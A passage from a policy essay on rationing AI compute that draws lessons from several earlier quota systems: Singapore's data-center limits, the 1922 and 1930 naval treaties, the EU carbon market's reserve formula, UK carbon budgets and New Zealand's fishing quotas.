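Many companies that could not build in Singapore built in Malaysia. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) reports that the pause redirected the largest cloud companies there. It cites the law firm White & Case, which calls Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data center hub and expects it to have 60 percent of Malaysia's capacity by 2030. Johor might have grown quickly anyway, because Singapore is so short of land and power. But the pause closed Singapore to new data centers for three years, and only 80 MW of capacity followed in the next four.

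Singapore's government accepts that some data center capacity will be built abroad. In 2023 the Economic Development Board praised the winning proposals for linking their Singapore sites to data centers in other countries. In the debate on the new law, however, two members of parliament asked whether stricter requirements would send investment to regional rivals.

The move of data centers to Johor partly serves Singapore's purposes, since they use no Singaporean land there. A national quota meant to limit AI would have achieved very little, because the same chips would be running a short drive away. Singapore's neighbors may eventually impose their own limits, and Thailand froze approvals for new projects in 2026. But Malaysia's restrictions apply to non-AI data centers, which leaves more of its electricity for AI.

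Companies that stay in Singapore have to compete for scarce space, which probably raises rents. In one sign of this scarcity, Keppel had let all of a 25 MW floating data center by June 2026, although it will not open until 2028 (Young, 2026, *Keppel eyes constrained markets as next frontier of data centre growth*). Higher rents hurt customers but benefit existing data center owners, who therefore have a reason to want small, infrequent rounds.

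### Why the total doesn't fall

Singapore rations only new capacity, so it can slow the growth of its total but can't reduce the total until old sites close. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) describes data centers as investments that last several decades. If sites lasted 30 years and closed at an even rate, a permanent freeze on all new capacity would lower the total by about 3 percent a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, holding effective compute constant would require cutting the total by two thirds every year.

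Each megawatt also supports more computation with each generation of chips. If computation per watt doubles every two years, a 50 MW site that opens 41 months after its award will have more than three times the computing power that 50 MW could have supported on the day of the award. Its owner can increase that computing power again by installing newer chips.

Owners of older sites can do the same, and can also replace ordinary servers with AI chips. Singapore had about 1,400 MW of data center capacity before the August awards. Converting a seventh of that to AI would add as much AI capacity as the whole second round, without anyone applying for an allocation. Many older buildings would first need new cooling, which would take time and money, but a limit on new megawatts doesn't prevent the conversion.

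A regulator could ration new chips instead of new buildings, because chips wear out or become obsolete in years rather than decades. But even if all chip sales stopped, total computing power would fall slowly at first, because most of the world's AI chips are new. If sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasts exactly five years, the total would fall by less than 2 percent in the first year and about 15 percent over three years. Most of the drop would come in the fifth year, when the chips from the last and largest year of sales wore out. To reduce the total sooner, a regulator would have to take away capacity that companies are already using.

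## The Washington Naval Treaty and ships already under construction

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, agreeing to give up battleships that were already in use or half built. Singapore has not taken away data center capacity in this way. The treaty was in force from August 1923 until the end of 1936. A battleship took about three years to build, and navies expected to keep it for at least twenty. The governments had to decide what to do with unfinished ships and how long to wait before reviewing the limits.

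### Tonnage, guns and dates

The main limit applied to capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battlecruisers. His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives each navy's allowance:

| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
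| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The treaty limited capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and carriers normally to 27,000 tons. It limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but navies could build any number of them.

Under a tonnage limit alone, a navy could have kept replacing old battleships with better ones, so the treaty also restricted when navies could build. No navy could start a new capital ship until November 12, 1931, ten years after the Washington conference opened, except for two British ships and limited French and Italian building. After that, a navy could replace a ship once it was 20 years old, and could start building the replacement three years before that.

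Tables in the treaty applied these rules to named ships up to 1942. Britain, for example, was to lay the keels of two battleships in 1931 and finish them in 1934, when it would scrap the *Iron Duke* and three other ships. By 1942 the United States and Britain would each have 15 modern capital ships.

The treaty also limited upgrades. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to an old ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but only France and Italy could fit larger guns. Singapore has no similar limit on upgrades to its older data centers.

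### What happened to the unfinished ships

When the conference opened, the United States was building 15 capital ships and had spent more than $330 million on them. Some were 60 to more than 80 percent complete. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap them all if Britain and Japan made similar sacrifices. In his speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he argued that if countries finished the ships they had started, their rivals would build more to match them. The three navies would scrap 66 ships in all, including older ones, according to The Spectator (1921).

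Japan did not want to give up the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list, and the United States and Britain agreed to let it keep the ship. According to an official statement carried in Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, the change made little difference to Japan's tonnage but gave it two ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, which were considerably better than older ships of similar weight. To restore the balance, the United States would finish two ships that were about 90 percent complete and scrap two old ones. Britain had only one ship of the newest type, so it was allowed to build two new ones and would scrap four old ships when the new ones were ready. U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* put the cost of the new ships at $40 million each.

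So exempting one ship led countries to complete two others and build two more. Exempting half-built data centers from a compute quota would likely prompt similar demands from countries that have fewer under way. Weight was also a poor measure of what a new ship could do, and a limit in megawatts has the same problem with new chips.

Of the 15 American ships, the navy finished two, converted two into aircraft carriers and scrapped eleven. A ship's fate didn't depend entirely on how close it was to completion. The December statement named the *Washington* as one of the two to be finished, but the final treaty listed it for scrapping, and the navy finished the *West Virginia* instead.

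The navies had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the condemned ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. Making a ship unfit for war meant removing the guns and either the engines or the side armor, among other things. The navies could then sink the ships or break them up, and each navy could convert one into a target. The treaty banned turning a condemned ship back into a warship, except as a carrier.

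### Battlecruisers that became aircraft carriers

Each country could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each from hulls that would otherwise be scrapped. The United States chose the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which it had begun as battlecruisers. They entered service in 1927, more than five years after the treaty was signed, and cost about $45 million each. Each displaced around 36,000 tons, and the treaty's 3,000-ton allowance for extra protection would account for the excess, though the negotiators had written that allowance for existing ships.

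Japan planned to convert two battlecruisers, the *Akagi* and the *Amagi*, into aircraft carriers. An earthquake wrecked the *Amagi*'s hull in 1923, so Japan instead converted the *Kaga*, a battleship it would otherwise have scrapped.

Conversion saved some of the money already spent, but it tied up part of the quota for a long time. The two American ships, officially 33,000 tons each, took up nearly half of the country's carrier allowance, and the navy could not normally replace them for 20 years. They were that large because they had been designed as a different kind of ship. By 1936 the governments still negotiating limits wanted carriers of no more than 23,000 tons.

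The negotiators of 1922 saw that aircraft carriers were changing quickly, so they classed every carrier that existed or was under construction in November 1921 as "experimental" and let navies replace it at any age. A compute quota could use a similar rule for early versions of a new kind of chip, so that companies wouldn't have to keep poor hardware to preserve their allowance.

### How the governments could change or leave the treaty

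The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, provided two ways to revise it. Any government could call a conference if it thought changed circumstances had materially affected its security at sea. The United States also had to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, "in view of possible technical and scientific developments". Either conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so the old limits would stay if the governments disagreed.

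A government that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice, and its departure would end the treaty for all five. The treaty would last until at least December 31, 1936, and continue after that until a notice period ran out. The tables therefore scheduled ships six years beyond the earliest date the treaty could end.

The eight years ran until August 1931, three months before navies could start building battleships again. The Spectator's *The Coming Naval Conference* (1929) reports that people had expected the conference to meet in 1932. By then, it might have had to deal with another set of half-built ships. Instead, the governments met in London in January 1930 and signed a new treaty in April.

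In the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to start any of the replacement battleships scheduled for 1931 to 1936, including ten American and ten British ships. They also agreed to take nine older ships out of service. The announcement came about 19 months before work could begin, so no shipyard had to abandon a hull. The navies kept their right to replace the old ships later.

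The three countries also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and set construction dates for some individual ships. For example, the United States could not start its sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1933 or finish it before 1936. If a country outside these limits built enough to threaten one of the three, the threatened country could increase its own tonnage after notifying the other two, which could then increase theirs in proportion.

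Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the last day on which notice could end the treaty in 1936. Ambassador Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they refused. In the American response, *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) pointed out that the limits would still apply for two years and offered to use the time to negotiate.

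The talks failed to save the ratios. According to Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Japan left the second London conference a few weeks after it began, because the others would not accept equal limits for all. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows how much had changed:

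| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Total tonnage of capital ships and carriers; size and guns of each ship | Adds totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies | Size and guns of each ship, with no totals |
| Next scheduled conference | After eight years in force | 1935 | 1941, if governments still wanted one |
| Notice | Two years to end the treaty | Notification before exceeding a limit in response to outsiders | Four months before starting a ship; three months before exceeding a limit |
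| Earliest end | December 31, 1936 | December 31, 1936 | December 31, 1942 |

Under the 1936 treaty, each government had to tell the others every year what it planned to build. The treaty limited guns to 14 inches, but the limit would go back to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937.

### Whether navies could plan around the dates

On one reading, the treaty's long fixed term gave navies a reliable building plan. The ceiling was certainly reliable. For more than a decade, American admirals could be confident that Japan would not add battleships beyond its allowance, and Congress could stop paying for an expensive race. Congress might have saved some of that money anyway, because it was unlikely to fund the whole American program.

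The replacement tables were a much less reliable guide. The three largest navies built none of the replacements scheduled for 1931 to 1936, and in 1936 the treaty ended. A shipyard or armor plant that had counted on those orders would have been left without the work. But because the governments changed the plan before work began, the change cost far less than the cancellations of 1922. A compute regulator could likewise publish a long schedule of allowances and reserve the right to change any part that builders have not yet acted on.

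France and Italy were slower to use their early building rights. Each could have started 35,000 tons of new capital ships in 1927 and again in 1929, but both still had those rights in 1930, and the London treaty preserved them. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, reports that Italy laid down two battleships in 1934 and France responded with the *Richelieu* in 1935. The two countries were then using allowances left over from the 1920s, at a time when relations were worse.

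### Whether eight years was too long

The other reading is that navies put their effort into whatever the treaty did not limit. Hughes had proposed limiting the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers to 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, but the conference did not agree on these totals. Admirals then rushed to build cruisers just below the 10,000-ton limit for each ship, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The first American cruisers designed under the treaty, the *Pensacola* class, weighed 9,100 tons and carried ten guns of the largest permitted size. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less were also exempt from the carrier limit until 1930. In the 1930s Japan set out to build up to its limits in every category and to invest in weapons that the treaties did not cover.

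This is good evidence that a partial limit moves investment elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against the eight-year interval, because the governments did not wait that long. President Coolidge, under pressure from Congress over the cost of cruisers, called a conference on smaller warships in Geneva in 1927. France and Italy stayed away, and the other three governments could not agree. A shorter interval in the treaty would have made those three meet, which they did anyway. *Peace and Disarmament*, a study of the Geneva conference, argues that its failure helped prepare the way for the London agreement three years later, so the early meeting may have been useful.

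More frequent reviews would also have given Japan more chances to contest its share. In 1922 it had 60 percent of the American allowance for capital ships. In 1930 it got about 65 percent for cruisers, 70 percent for destroyers and equality in submarines, and by 1934 it wanted equality overall. Davis, who was trying to get the new treaty ratified, told the Senate that governments had rejected the Washington treaty "because of its rigidity" and that a more flexible one might last longer. But Japan's complaint about rigidity concerned the ratio. A technical review would be safer if it could change the total or the unit of measurement without reopening each country's share.

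### How a data center differs from a battleship

The United States took more than five years to turn two battlecruisers into carriers. A data center operator can switch many of its chips from serving customers to training a new model in days, or perhaps hours, by changing their software. The number of chips a country has installed is therefore a much weaker guide to how it will use them next month than the number of battleships was, which is one reason some proposals also restrict how owners use existing chips.

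The American proposal of 1921 left naval aircraft unlimited because people could easily adapt some commercial aircraft for war. AI chips are more like those aircraft than like battleships, although governments can at least count the chips.

Slow construction also made it safer to let a country leave the treaty. After Japan gave notice in December 1934, it could not lawfully start a battleship outside the limits until January 1937. At the three-year pace in the treaty's tables, it would not have finished one until about January 1940, so its rivals had five years to respond. A government leaving a compute agreement could use its existing chips for forbidden purposes the day the agreement ended, so two years' notice would give its rivals little more than two years to respond.

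Cuts would also be harder to accept for data centers than for battleships. Scrapping a battleship saves a government the cost of a crew and fuel, and the government can write off the loss. A data center earns money, and its lenders expect repayment. But owners may replace chips after about five years, compared with twenty for battleships, so a regulator who cut allowances only when equipment wore out would wait a quarter as long for the whole stock to turn over.

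The biggest difference is that a compute quota would loosen after a failed review. After Geneva, the cap on battleships was still about as strict as it had been in 1922, so the governments could safely wait three years to try again. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a compute quota would allow 27 times as much effective compute after three years, and about 6,600 times as much after eight. Any government that wanted looser limits could get them by refusing to agree. To prevent that, the parties would have to decide at the start that the quota shrinks on a set schedule unless they all agree to stop it.

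## Carbon markets and fishing quotas

Like data centers, power stations and fishing fleets cost a lot and take years to pay for themselves. In the European Union's carbon market, power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the number of new allowances falls every year on a set schedule unless lawmakers change the rule. New Zealand gave fishing companies permanent quotas in tonnes in 1986, found that it couldn't afford to cut them, and in 1990 replaced them with shares of a total that could change every year.

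### Allowances that expired in 2007

The EU runs its market in trading periods, which have become longer:

| Trading period | Years | Yearly reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–07 | 3 | None; national plans set the totals |
| 2008–12 | 5 | None; national plans set the totals |
| 2013–20 | 8 | 1.74% |
| 2021–30 | 10 | 2.2% to 2023, 4.3% for 2024–27, 4.4% from 2028 |
| 2031–40 (proposed) | 10 | 3.7% to 2035, then 1.7% |

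The factor is a percentage of a fixed base amount, so the cap falls in a straight line.

In the first period, governments issued more allowances than companies turned out to need. An allowance cost about €30 in April 2006, but the price dropped sharply that month when the first audited emissions figures showed the surplus. Companies could not carry allowances from 2007 into 2008, so spare ones would soon be worthless, and by the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents. Companies that had bought cleaner equipment to sell their spare allowances could then get almost nothing for them.

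Since 2008, companies in the EU carbon market have been able to save allowances for later periods. According to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), they carried 1.75 billion into 2013, slightly less than a year's emissions. About 1.1 billion of these came from international credits that companies had used in place of allowances. Saving kept the price from falling to zero again, but it also let one period's surplus lower prices in the next. In 2015 the price was still well below €10, according to Budín's *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* (2026).

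### Changes within a ten-year period

Partway through a ten-year trading period, the EU changed how fast its emissions cap falls. In 2018 it had set a reduction factor of 2.2 percent for 2021 to 2030. In 2023 it nearly doubled the factor, starting the following January. A factory owner who had planned in 2019 for the slower decline had less than a year to prepare for the faster one.

The next change may slow the cuts instead. On July 17, 2026, the European Commission proposed rules for 2031 to 2040, which Oeko-Institut's *Out of balance* analyzes. ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, calculates that the current factor would end the supply of new allowances around 2039. From 2031 until then, it would remove about 40 percent of the base amount. The proposal would remove 27 percent over the decade, so the EU would still be issuing allowances in the 2040s.

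The proposal also sets a factor of 1.7 percent for the late 2030s, which rises to 2.7 percent if the EU can't buy good-quality international credits, according to HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026). A company can therefore prepare for two known outcomes instead of waiting for another round of legislation.

Loosening a quota hurts investors too. A steelmaker that paid for low-carbon furnaces because it expected allowances to run out in 2039 now has competitors who may be able to keep their old furnaces longer. Similarly, a developer that had bought another company's compute allowance at a high price would lose if the regulator raised everyone's limit.

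### One year of the Market Stability Reserve

The EU also adjusts supply between these decisions. Its Market Stability Reserve, in operation since 2019, withdraws allowances from government auctions when companies hold too many and releases some when they hold too few. If $S$ is the surplus in millions of allowances, the amount $W$ that the reserve withdraws over twelve months is

$$W = \begin{cases} 0.24\,S & \text{if } S > 1{,}096 \\ S - 833 & \text{if } 833 \le S \le 1{,}096 \\ 0 & \text{if } 400 \le S < 833 \\ -100 & \text{if } S < 400 \end{cases}$$

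where a negative number means a release. The middle band avoids a sudden jump. At a surplus of 1,096 million, both of the first two lines give 263 million, and the withdrawal then falls gradually to zero at 833 million. If the 24 percent rate applied all the way down, a difference of one allowance at 833 million would change the year's supply by 200 million.

The European Commission calculated the surplus at the end of 2025 as follows, in millions:

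| Item | Allowances |
|---|---|
| Saved from 2008–12 | 1,749.5 |
| Given out free, 2013–25 | 9,229.7 |
| Auctioned, 2013–25 | 8,779.4 |
| Sold for an innovation fund or used by governments | 337.0 |
| International credits used, 2013–20 | 497.2 |
| Less emissions and voluntary cancellations | −19,569.4 |
| **Surplus** | **1,023.5** |

The exact surplus was 1,023,494,202, which falls in the middle band. Subtracting 833 million gives a withdrawal of 190,494,202 allowances, spread evenly over the twelve months from September 1, 2026. A year earlier, the surplus was 1,148,049,585 and the withdrawal was 24 percent of that, or 275,531,900. An 11 percent fall in the surplus reduced the withdrawal by 31 percent. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that the surplus was below the upper threshold for the first time.

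The Commission published the figure on May 29, so companies had three months' notice. *Forthcoming publication of the annual surplus indicator* (2026), released on May 4, gave the day and hour in advance because the figure can move prices. Three months is very short for someone building a power station, but analysts can estimate the result much earlier because they know the formula and can follow emissions and auctions during the year. The figure is also rather old by the time the reserve has finished acting on it. The last withdrawals based on the December 2025 surplus will take place in August 2027, 20 months later.

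### A formula that lawmakers keep changing

An investor can calculate exactly how many allowances the reserve will withdraw next year but may still not know what formula it will use in five years. In 2026 alone, EU institutions worked on two changes to the reserve.

Since 2023, allowances above 400 million in the EU carbon market's reserve have been cancelled. During 2025 the Commission added about 270 million to the 400 million already there, and by January 1, 2026, cancellation had brought the reserve back to 400 million. More than 3 billion allowances have been cancelled this way, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending cancellation. Governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional compromise in October that keeps it but raises the threshold to 700 million.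 Parliament backed the deal on November 24 by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

The other change is in the July proposal, in which the European Commission wants to halve the 24 percent rate to 12 percent and adjust the reserve to a shrinking market after 2030. Thresholds set as fixed numbers of allowances become less suitable as the cap falls, because 833 million allowances are a much larger share of a smaller market.

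Allowances had once traded below €10, but on the day of the proposal they were trading at €79.11, according to S&P Global. The reserve probably helped raise the price, but the EU also tightened the cap several times, so the price alone can't show how much difference the formula made. It also can't show whether longer trading periods led companies to invest more. Mondaq's *The revision of the EU Emissions Trading System* reports that emissions from the covered sectors fell by more than half between 2005 and 2025, but recessions, fuel prices and subsidies for renewable energy also affected them.

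### Britain's carbon budgets

The United Kingdom sets its national limits much further ahead. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, each carbon budget limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years, and Parliament approves it about twelve years before it starts. The UK government's *Carbon budgets* lists a sixth budget of 965 million tonnes for 2033 to 2037, which became law in 2021, and a seventh of 535 million for 2038 to 2042. Miliband (2026), the energy secretary, presented the draft of the seventh to Parliament on June 2, and it became law on June 24 (Climate Change Laws of the World, *The Seventh Carbon Budget*, 2026), eleven and a half years before it starts.

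An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends each number. The government can choose a different one if it explains why, but Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that no government has done so.

The Act sets no regular date for reopening a budget. A minister can alter one only if significant changes have affected the basis for the original decision. If the five-year budget period has already begun, those changes must have happened since it began. The minister must first get the committee's advice and consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Parliament must approve the alteration. Nobody can alter a budget after its period has ended, so a government can't rewrite a target it has missed.

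A compute treaty could copy this arrangement, but "significant changes" would be a poor test. With efficiency tripling every year, any government could plausibly argue at any time that the basis for the quota had changed. Negotiators would need a numerical threshold instead, such as measured efficiency growth of more than twice the forecast rate.

The long notice works for carbon because a tonne emitted in 2040 will warm the planet about as much as a tonne emitted now. If efficiency tripled every year, a compute quota fixed eleven and a half years ahead would allow around 300,000 times as much effective compute at the end of that period as at the start.

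Carbon budgets bind the government, not individual companies. The owner of a gas power station knows roughly how much the whole country may emit in 2040, but not whether ministers will cut emissions from power stations, cars or homes. A national compute quota would leave a data center owner with the same uncertainty until the government divided up the quota.

### Why New Zealand promised tonnes

New Zealand introduced its fishing quota system on October 1, 1986. Each quota gave its owner the right to catch a fixed weight of one kind of fish in one area every year, forever. Owners could sell, lease or mortgage their quota. The government could raise the total catch by selling more quota, but lowering it generally required buying quota back at the market price.

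*ITQs in New Zealand* (Mace and Sissenwine, 1992) reports that officials thought fixed amounts would give companies more certainty. They also expected to make money. They believed the first catch limits were cautious and fish stocks would grow under better management, so future governments would mostly be selling quota.

The government had to start by buying back entitlements, because the ministry based each company's quota on its past catches, and in many fisheries these added up to more than the new limit. It invited owners to name a price for giving up some of their entitlement. At those prices, buying 60 percent of the necessary reduction would have cost NZ$100 million, according to *Allocation, Trade and Holding of Quota*, a history of the system. The government instead set a price that would get it about a quarter of the reduction. It then held another round at a price about 20 percent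 lower, warning that it would cut any remaining excess without payment. In all, it paid NZ$42.4 million for 15,700 tonnes and removed another 9,500 tonnes through proportional cuts.

Mace and Sissenwine suspect that much of this money bought nothing. Owners could choose their best two years out of three, and about 1,400 of 1,800 appealed for more. Snapper claims reached 12,200 tonnes, while the catch in the last year before quotas was 8,600. To try to prevent inflated claims, the ministry had announced in 1983 that past catches would count but waited until May 1985 to say which years.

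A compute regulator would face the same problem if it compensated companies for lost allowances based on planned capacity, because companies would announce data centers they never meant to build. It would be safer to base compensation on chips already installed, or on foundations visible in satellite images taken before the regulator announced the compensation.

### The orange roughy cuts

Orange roughy, a deep-water fish, became one of New Zealand's most valuable exports. Its total catch limit peaked at 63,110 tonnes in 1988. Research then showed that the fish lived longer and bred much more slowly than scientists had assumed. For the largest stock, the limit was at least three times what the fishery could sustain.

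Mace and Sissenwine estimated the cost of buying back enough orange roughy quota at NZ$60 million to NZ$150 million. The system had earned the government about NZ$144 million in its first three years, NZ$84 million from selling and leasing quota and the rest from a yearly charge on quota owners. An early plan would have put this money into a fund for buying back quota, but the government never created the fund and spent the money on other things.

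Because the government had promised to pay quota owners for cuts, it hardly cut any catch limits for three years. By 1989 scientists had estimated the sustainable catch for 110 combinations of species and area. In 82 of them, it was more than 10 percent below the legal limit. Across all their estimates, it was less than half the limit in 36 cases. After the first buyback, the government bought back no more quota to lower limits, so its promise to pay protected quota owners mainly by discouraging cuts.

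In September 1989 the government and the fishing industry agreed to make each quota a proportion of the catch limit the minister set each year. The change took effect on April 1, 1990. If a company held 10 percent of the quota for a stock and the limit fell from 1,000 tonnes to 600, the company's catch fell from 100 tonnes to 60, and the government owed it no compensation. If the limit rose, the company generally got its part of the increase for free. Later legislation divided each fishery into 100 million shares and gave their owners a new catch entitlement every year.

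### Who paid for the change

The reform moved the risk of a wrong fish stock estimate from taxpayers to quota owners. To win the owners' consent, the government agreed to freeze the yearly charge for five years and return the revenue to them as compensation for quota cuts.

The compensation was smaller than companies had expected. Orange roughy was among the species whose quotas were most likely to be cut and among those that brought in the most in charges, so larger cuts left less money to share out. The industry sued for NZ$150 million and settled out of court.

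The government could now make large cuts. By the end of 1991 it had reduced the limit for the Challenger stock of orange roughy from 12,000 tonnes to 1,900. It cut the limit for the largest orange roughy stock, on the Chatham Rise, from 32,800 to 23,800, and the limit for hoki from 250,000 to 200,000. But most limits still didn't change from year to year, partly because scientists had too little data. The sustainable catch on the Chatham Rise was 7,000 to 9,000 tonnes. The government had agreed to reduce the limit there by 5,000 tonnes a year until it reached a sustainable level, then postponed the cuts while companies opposed them. With quotas set as shares, the government no longer had to pay for a cut, but companies still had a strong reason to resist one.

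It is hard to tell how any of this affected investment. The fishing industry's assets rose from NZ$353 million in 1983 to NZ$550 million in 1987, but high inflation accounts for roughly all of the increase, and the figures end about a year after quotas began. Mace and Sissenwine also mention a 1989 industry review, which found that companies were delaying major investments because of uncertainty over Māori fishing rights, but they don't report how much investment was delayed. The review suggests that investors worried about who would end up owning the quota, at a time when catch limits hardly changed.

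### A debt that lasted forty years

One promise from 1986 stayed in force after the reform and caused trouble for decades. Owners who had lost quota to proportional cuts, rather than selling it to the government, received "28N rights", named after a section of the Fisheries Act. The rights gave them first claim on any future increase, free of charge, up to the amount they had lost.

Under the original system, only the government bore the cost of these rights, because it gave away quota it could otherwise have sold. Under the new system, the shares of a fishery always add up to 100 percent, so any share that goes to a rights holder has to come from other owners. Boldt (2025) describes the effects as "random and capricious" in the New Zealand High Court judgment *Te Ohu Kai Moana Trustee Ltd v The Attorney-General*.

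Suppose a fishery has a limit of 100 tonnes, and someone who owns no quota in it holds rights to the first 10 tonnes of any increase. (In practice, a rights holder must also have kept some quota in the fishery.) If the limit rises to 110, the rights holder gets 10 tonnes, or about 9 percent of the fishery. If the limit instead falls to 50 and then recovers to 60, the rights holder gets the same 10 tonnes, but they are now 17 percent of the fishery. The other owners are left with 83 percent, even after the limit returns to 100. If the fishery closed completely and reopened with a limit of 10 tonnes, the rights holder would own all of it.

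Māori were among the owners who lost shares. They had received 10 percent of existing quota under a 1989 law, and that transfer became part of a 1992 settlement in which they gave up their claims to commercial fishing rights under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Māori did not take part in the 1989 talks about proportional shares. In March 2025 Boldt ruled that taking settlement quota without redress breached the 1992 agreement, and left the two sides to negotiate the redress. *A Breach of the Fisheries Settlement* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the government has appealed. Jackson thinks money is the most likely form of redress because changing the 28N rights would break promises to their holders.

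In 1986, officials avoided paying cash by promising some owners a fixed number of tonnes of fish later. Almost forty years later, the courts were still deciding who owed what. A compute regulator who compensates builders with priority for future allowances should say from the start what happens to that priority if the quota changes from a fixed amount to a share of the total.

### Saving compute for later

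Carbon traders can save allowances without doing much harm because an allowance always covers one tonne, whereas a saved compute allowance permits more effective compute as efficiency improves. Suppose a use limit gives a developer $10^{25}$ operations a year and efficiency triples annually. If the developer uses each allowance in the year it is issued, its effective compute is $10^{25}$ in the first year, $3 \times 10^{25}$ in the second and $9 \times 10^{25}$ in the third. If it saves all three allowances for the third year, it can do a single training run with $27 \times 10^{25}$. That is three times the largest run it could otherwise have done, and more than twice the three-year total of $13 \times 10^{25}$.

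A regulator could shrink saved allowances as efficiency improves, so that operations saved for one year count for a third and those saved for two years count for a ninth. In the third year the developer could then use $1 + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{9}$ times its annual allowance, for an effective total of $13 \times 10^{25}$, the same as a developer that never saved. The discount removes the reward for waiting, but the developer can still put three years of compute into one model. A quota meant to prevent very large training runs therefore also needs a limit on the size of each run.

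The discount also depends on an estimate of how fast efficiency grows. If the regulator assumed that efficiency would triple each year but it grew sixfold each year, an allowance saved for two years would be four times as powerful as intended.

Banning savings also has a drawback, as became clear in the carbon market in 2007. A developer that couldn't carry spare operations from December into January would run almost any experiment rather than let them expire. Short accounting periods would limit this waste, because a developer on a monthly budget can never have more than a month's operations left over.

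Under a limit on the stock of chips, companies would save permission to install chips. A builder whose electrical transformers arrive a year late has a good reason to want its allowance held over. The regulator could extend the allowance until the site opens, but measure it in H100-equivalents and adjust it to the level that applies to everyone else by then. If the allowance were in megawatts, a late builder would get more computing power by waiting, because it would install newer chips.

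### A formula for compute

The European Commission can calculate the surplus of carbon allowances exactly because companies report their emissions and official registries track every allowance. Nobody has a comparable record for algorithmic efficiency. If a formula divided the quota by efficiency, a firm that began with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have about 56,000 after two years if efficiency was estimated to triple each year, and about 14,000 if it was estimated to grow sixfold. The firm's bank would know the formula but not the future quota, though it could work out how each outcome would affect the loan.

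Developers could also influence the measurement. They run most of the experiments that show how efficient their methods are, and a formula of this kind would give them a reason to keep their best results secret. Inspectors would need access to training records, much as auditors check a factory's emissions.

Delay matters much more for compute quotas than for carbon. On the European timetable, each adjustment uses data that are eight months old when it begins and twenty months old when it ends. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by a factor of 2.1 in eight months and 6.2 in twenty. A formula for adjusting compute quotas would therefore work best as a correction to quotas already scheduled to shrink.

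A regulator could make such corrections without reacting to every doubtful estimate by copying the reserve's middle band. Suppose the schedule assumes threefold growth, and the regulator ignores any measurement up to 1.5 times as high, or 4.5-fold. An estimate of fourfold growth would change nothing. An estimate of sixfold growth would be 1.33 times the tolerated level, so the regulator would cut the quota by an extra 25 percent. Just above the tolerated level, the extra cut would be close to zero. Noisy data would then rarely surprise builders, but the quota could be up to 1.5 times too loose after one year, and the error could grow if this happened every year.

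Fixed thresholds, such as the EU's 833 million allowances, lose their meaning as the market shrinks, and the EU now has to correct this by legislation. A ratio such as "1.5 times the forecast" also avoids this problem, because it would make as much sense in 2035 as in 2027.

### A lasting share of a shrinking total

Suppose a company owns a permanent 5 percent share of a world total of 10 million H100-equivalents, which allows it to run 500,000. If governments cut the total by two thirds a year to offset a tripling of efficiency, after two years the company still owns 5 percent, but can run only about 56,000. An owner of Challenger orange roughy quota saw a similar drop when the catch allowed by a share fell from 1,200 tonnes to 190.

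The share does protect the company against losing its place to a rival. New Zealand's shares divide a total that the minister has already set, whereas the US export rule set some of its limits as shares of a company's own computing power, which left the total free to grow. If governments agreed on lasting shares of a compute quota, they would have only the total to discuss at each review, and could avoid reopening the kind of argument over ratios that ended the naval treaties.

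Letting owners sell their shares would also reduce the waste after a cut. If three companies each had a full data center and the total fell by two thirds, one could buy the others' shares and keep its site running at full capacity, and the sellers would be paid. In New Zealand, owners of fishing quota made more than 15,000 sales in the first year and a half, and the ten largest companies went from holding 57 percent of all quota to 80 percent. The law limited a company to 35 percent of the quota for a species in one area and 20 percent overall. A compute regulator might want lower limits, since people who worry about powerful AI often worry about a few companies controlling it.

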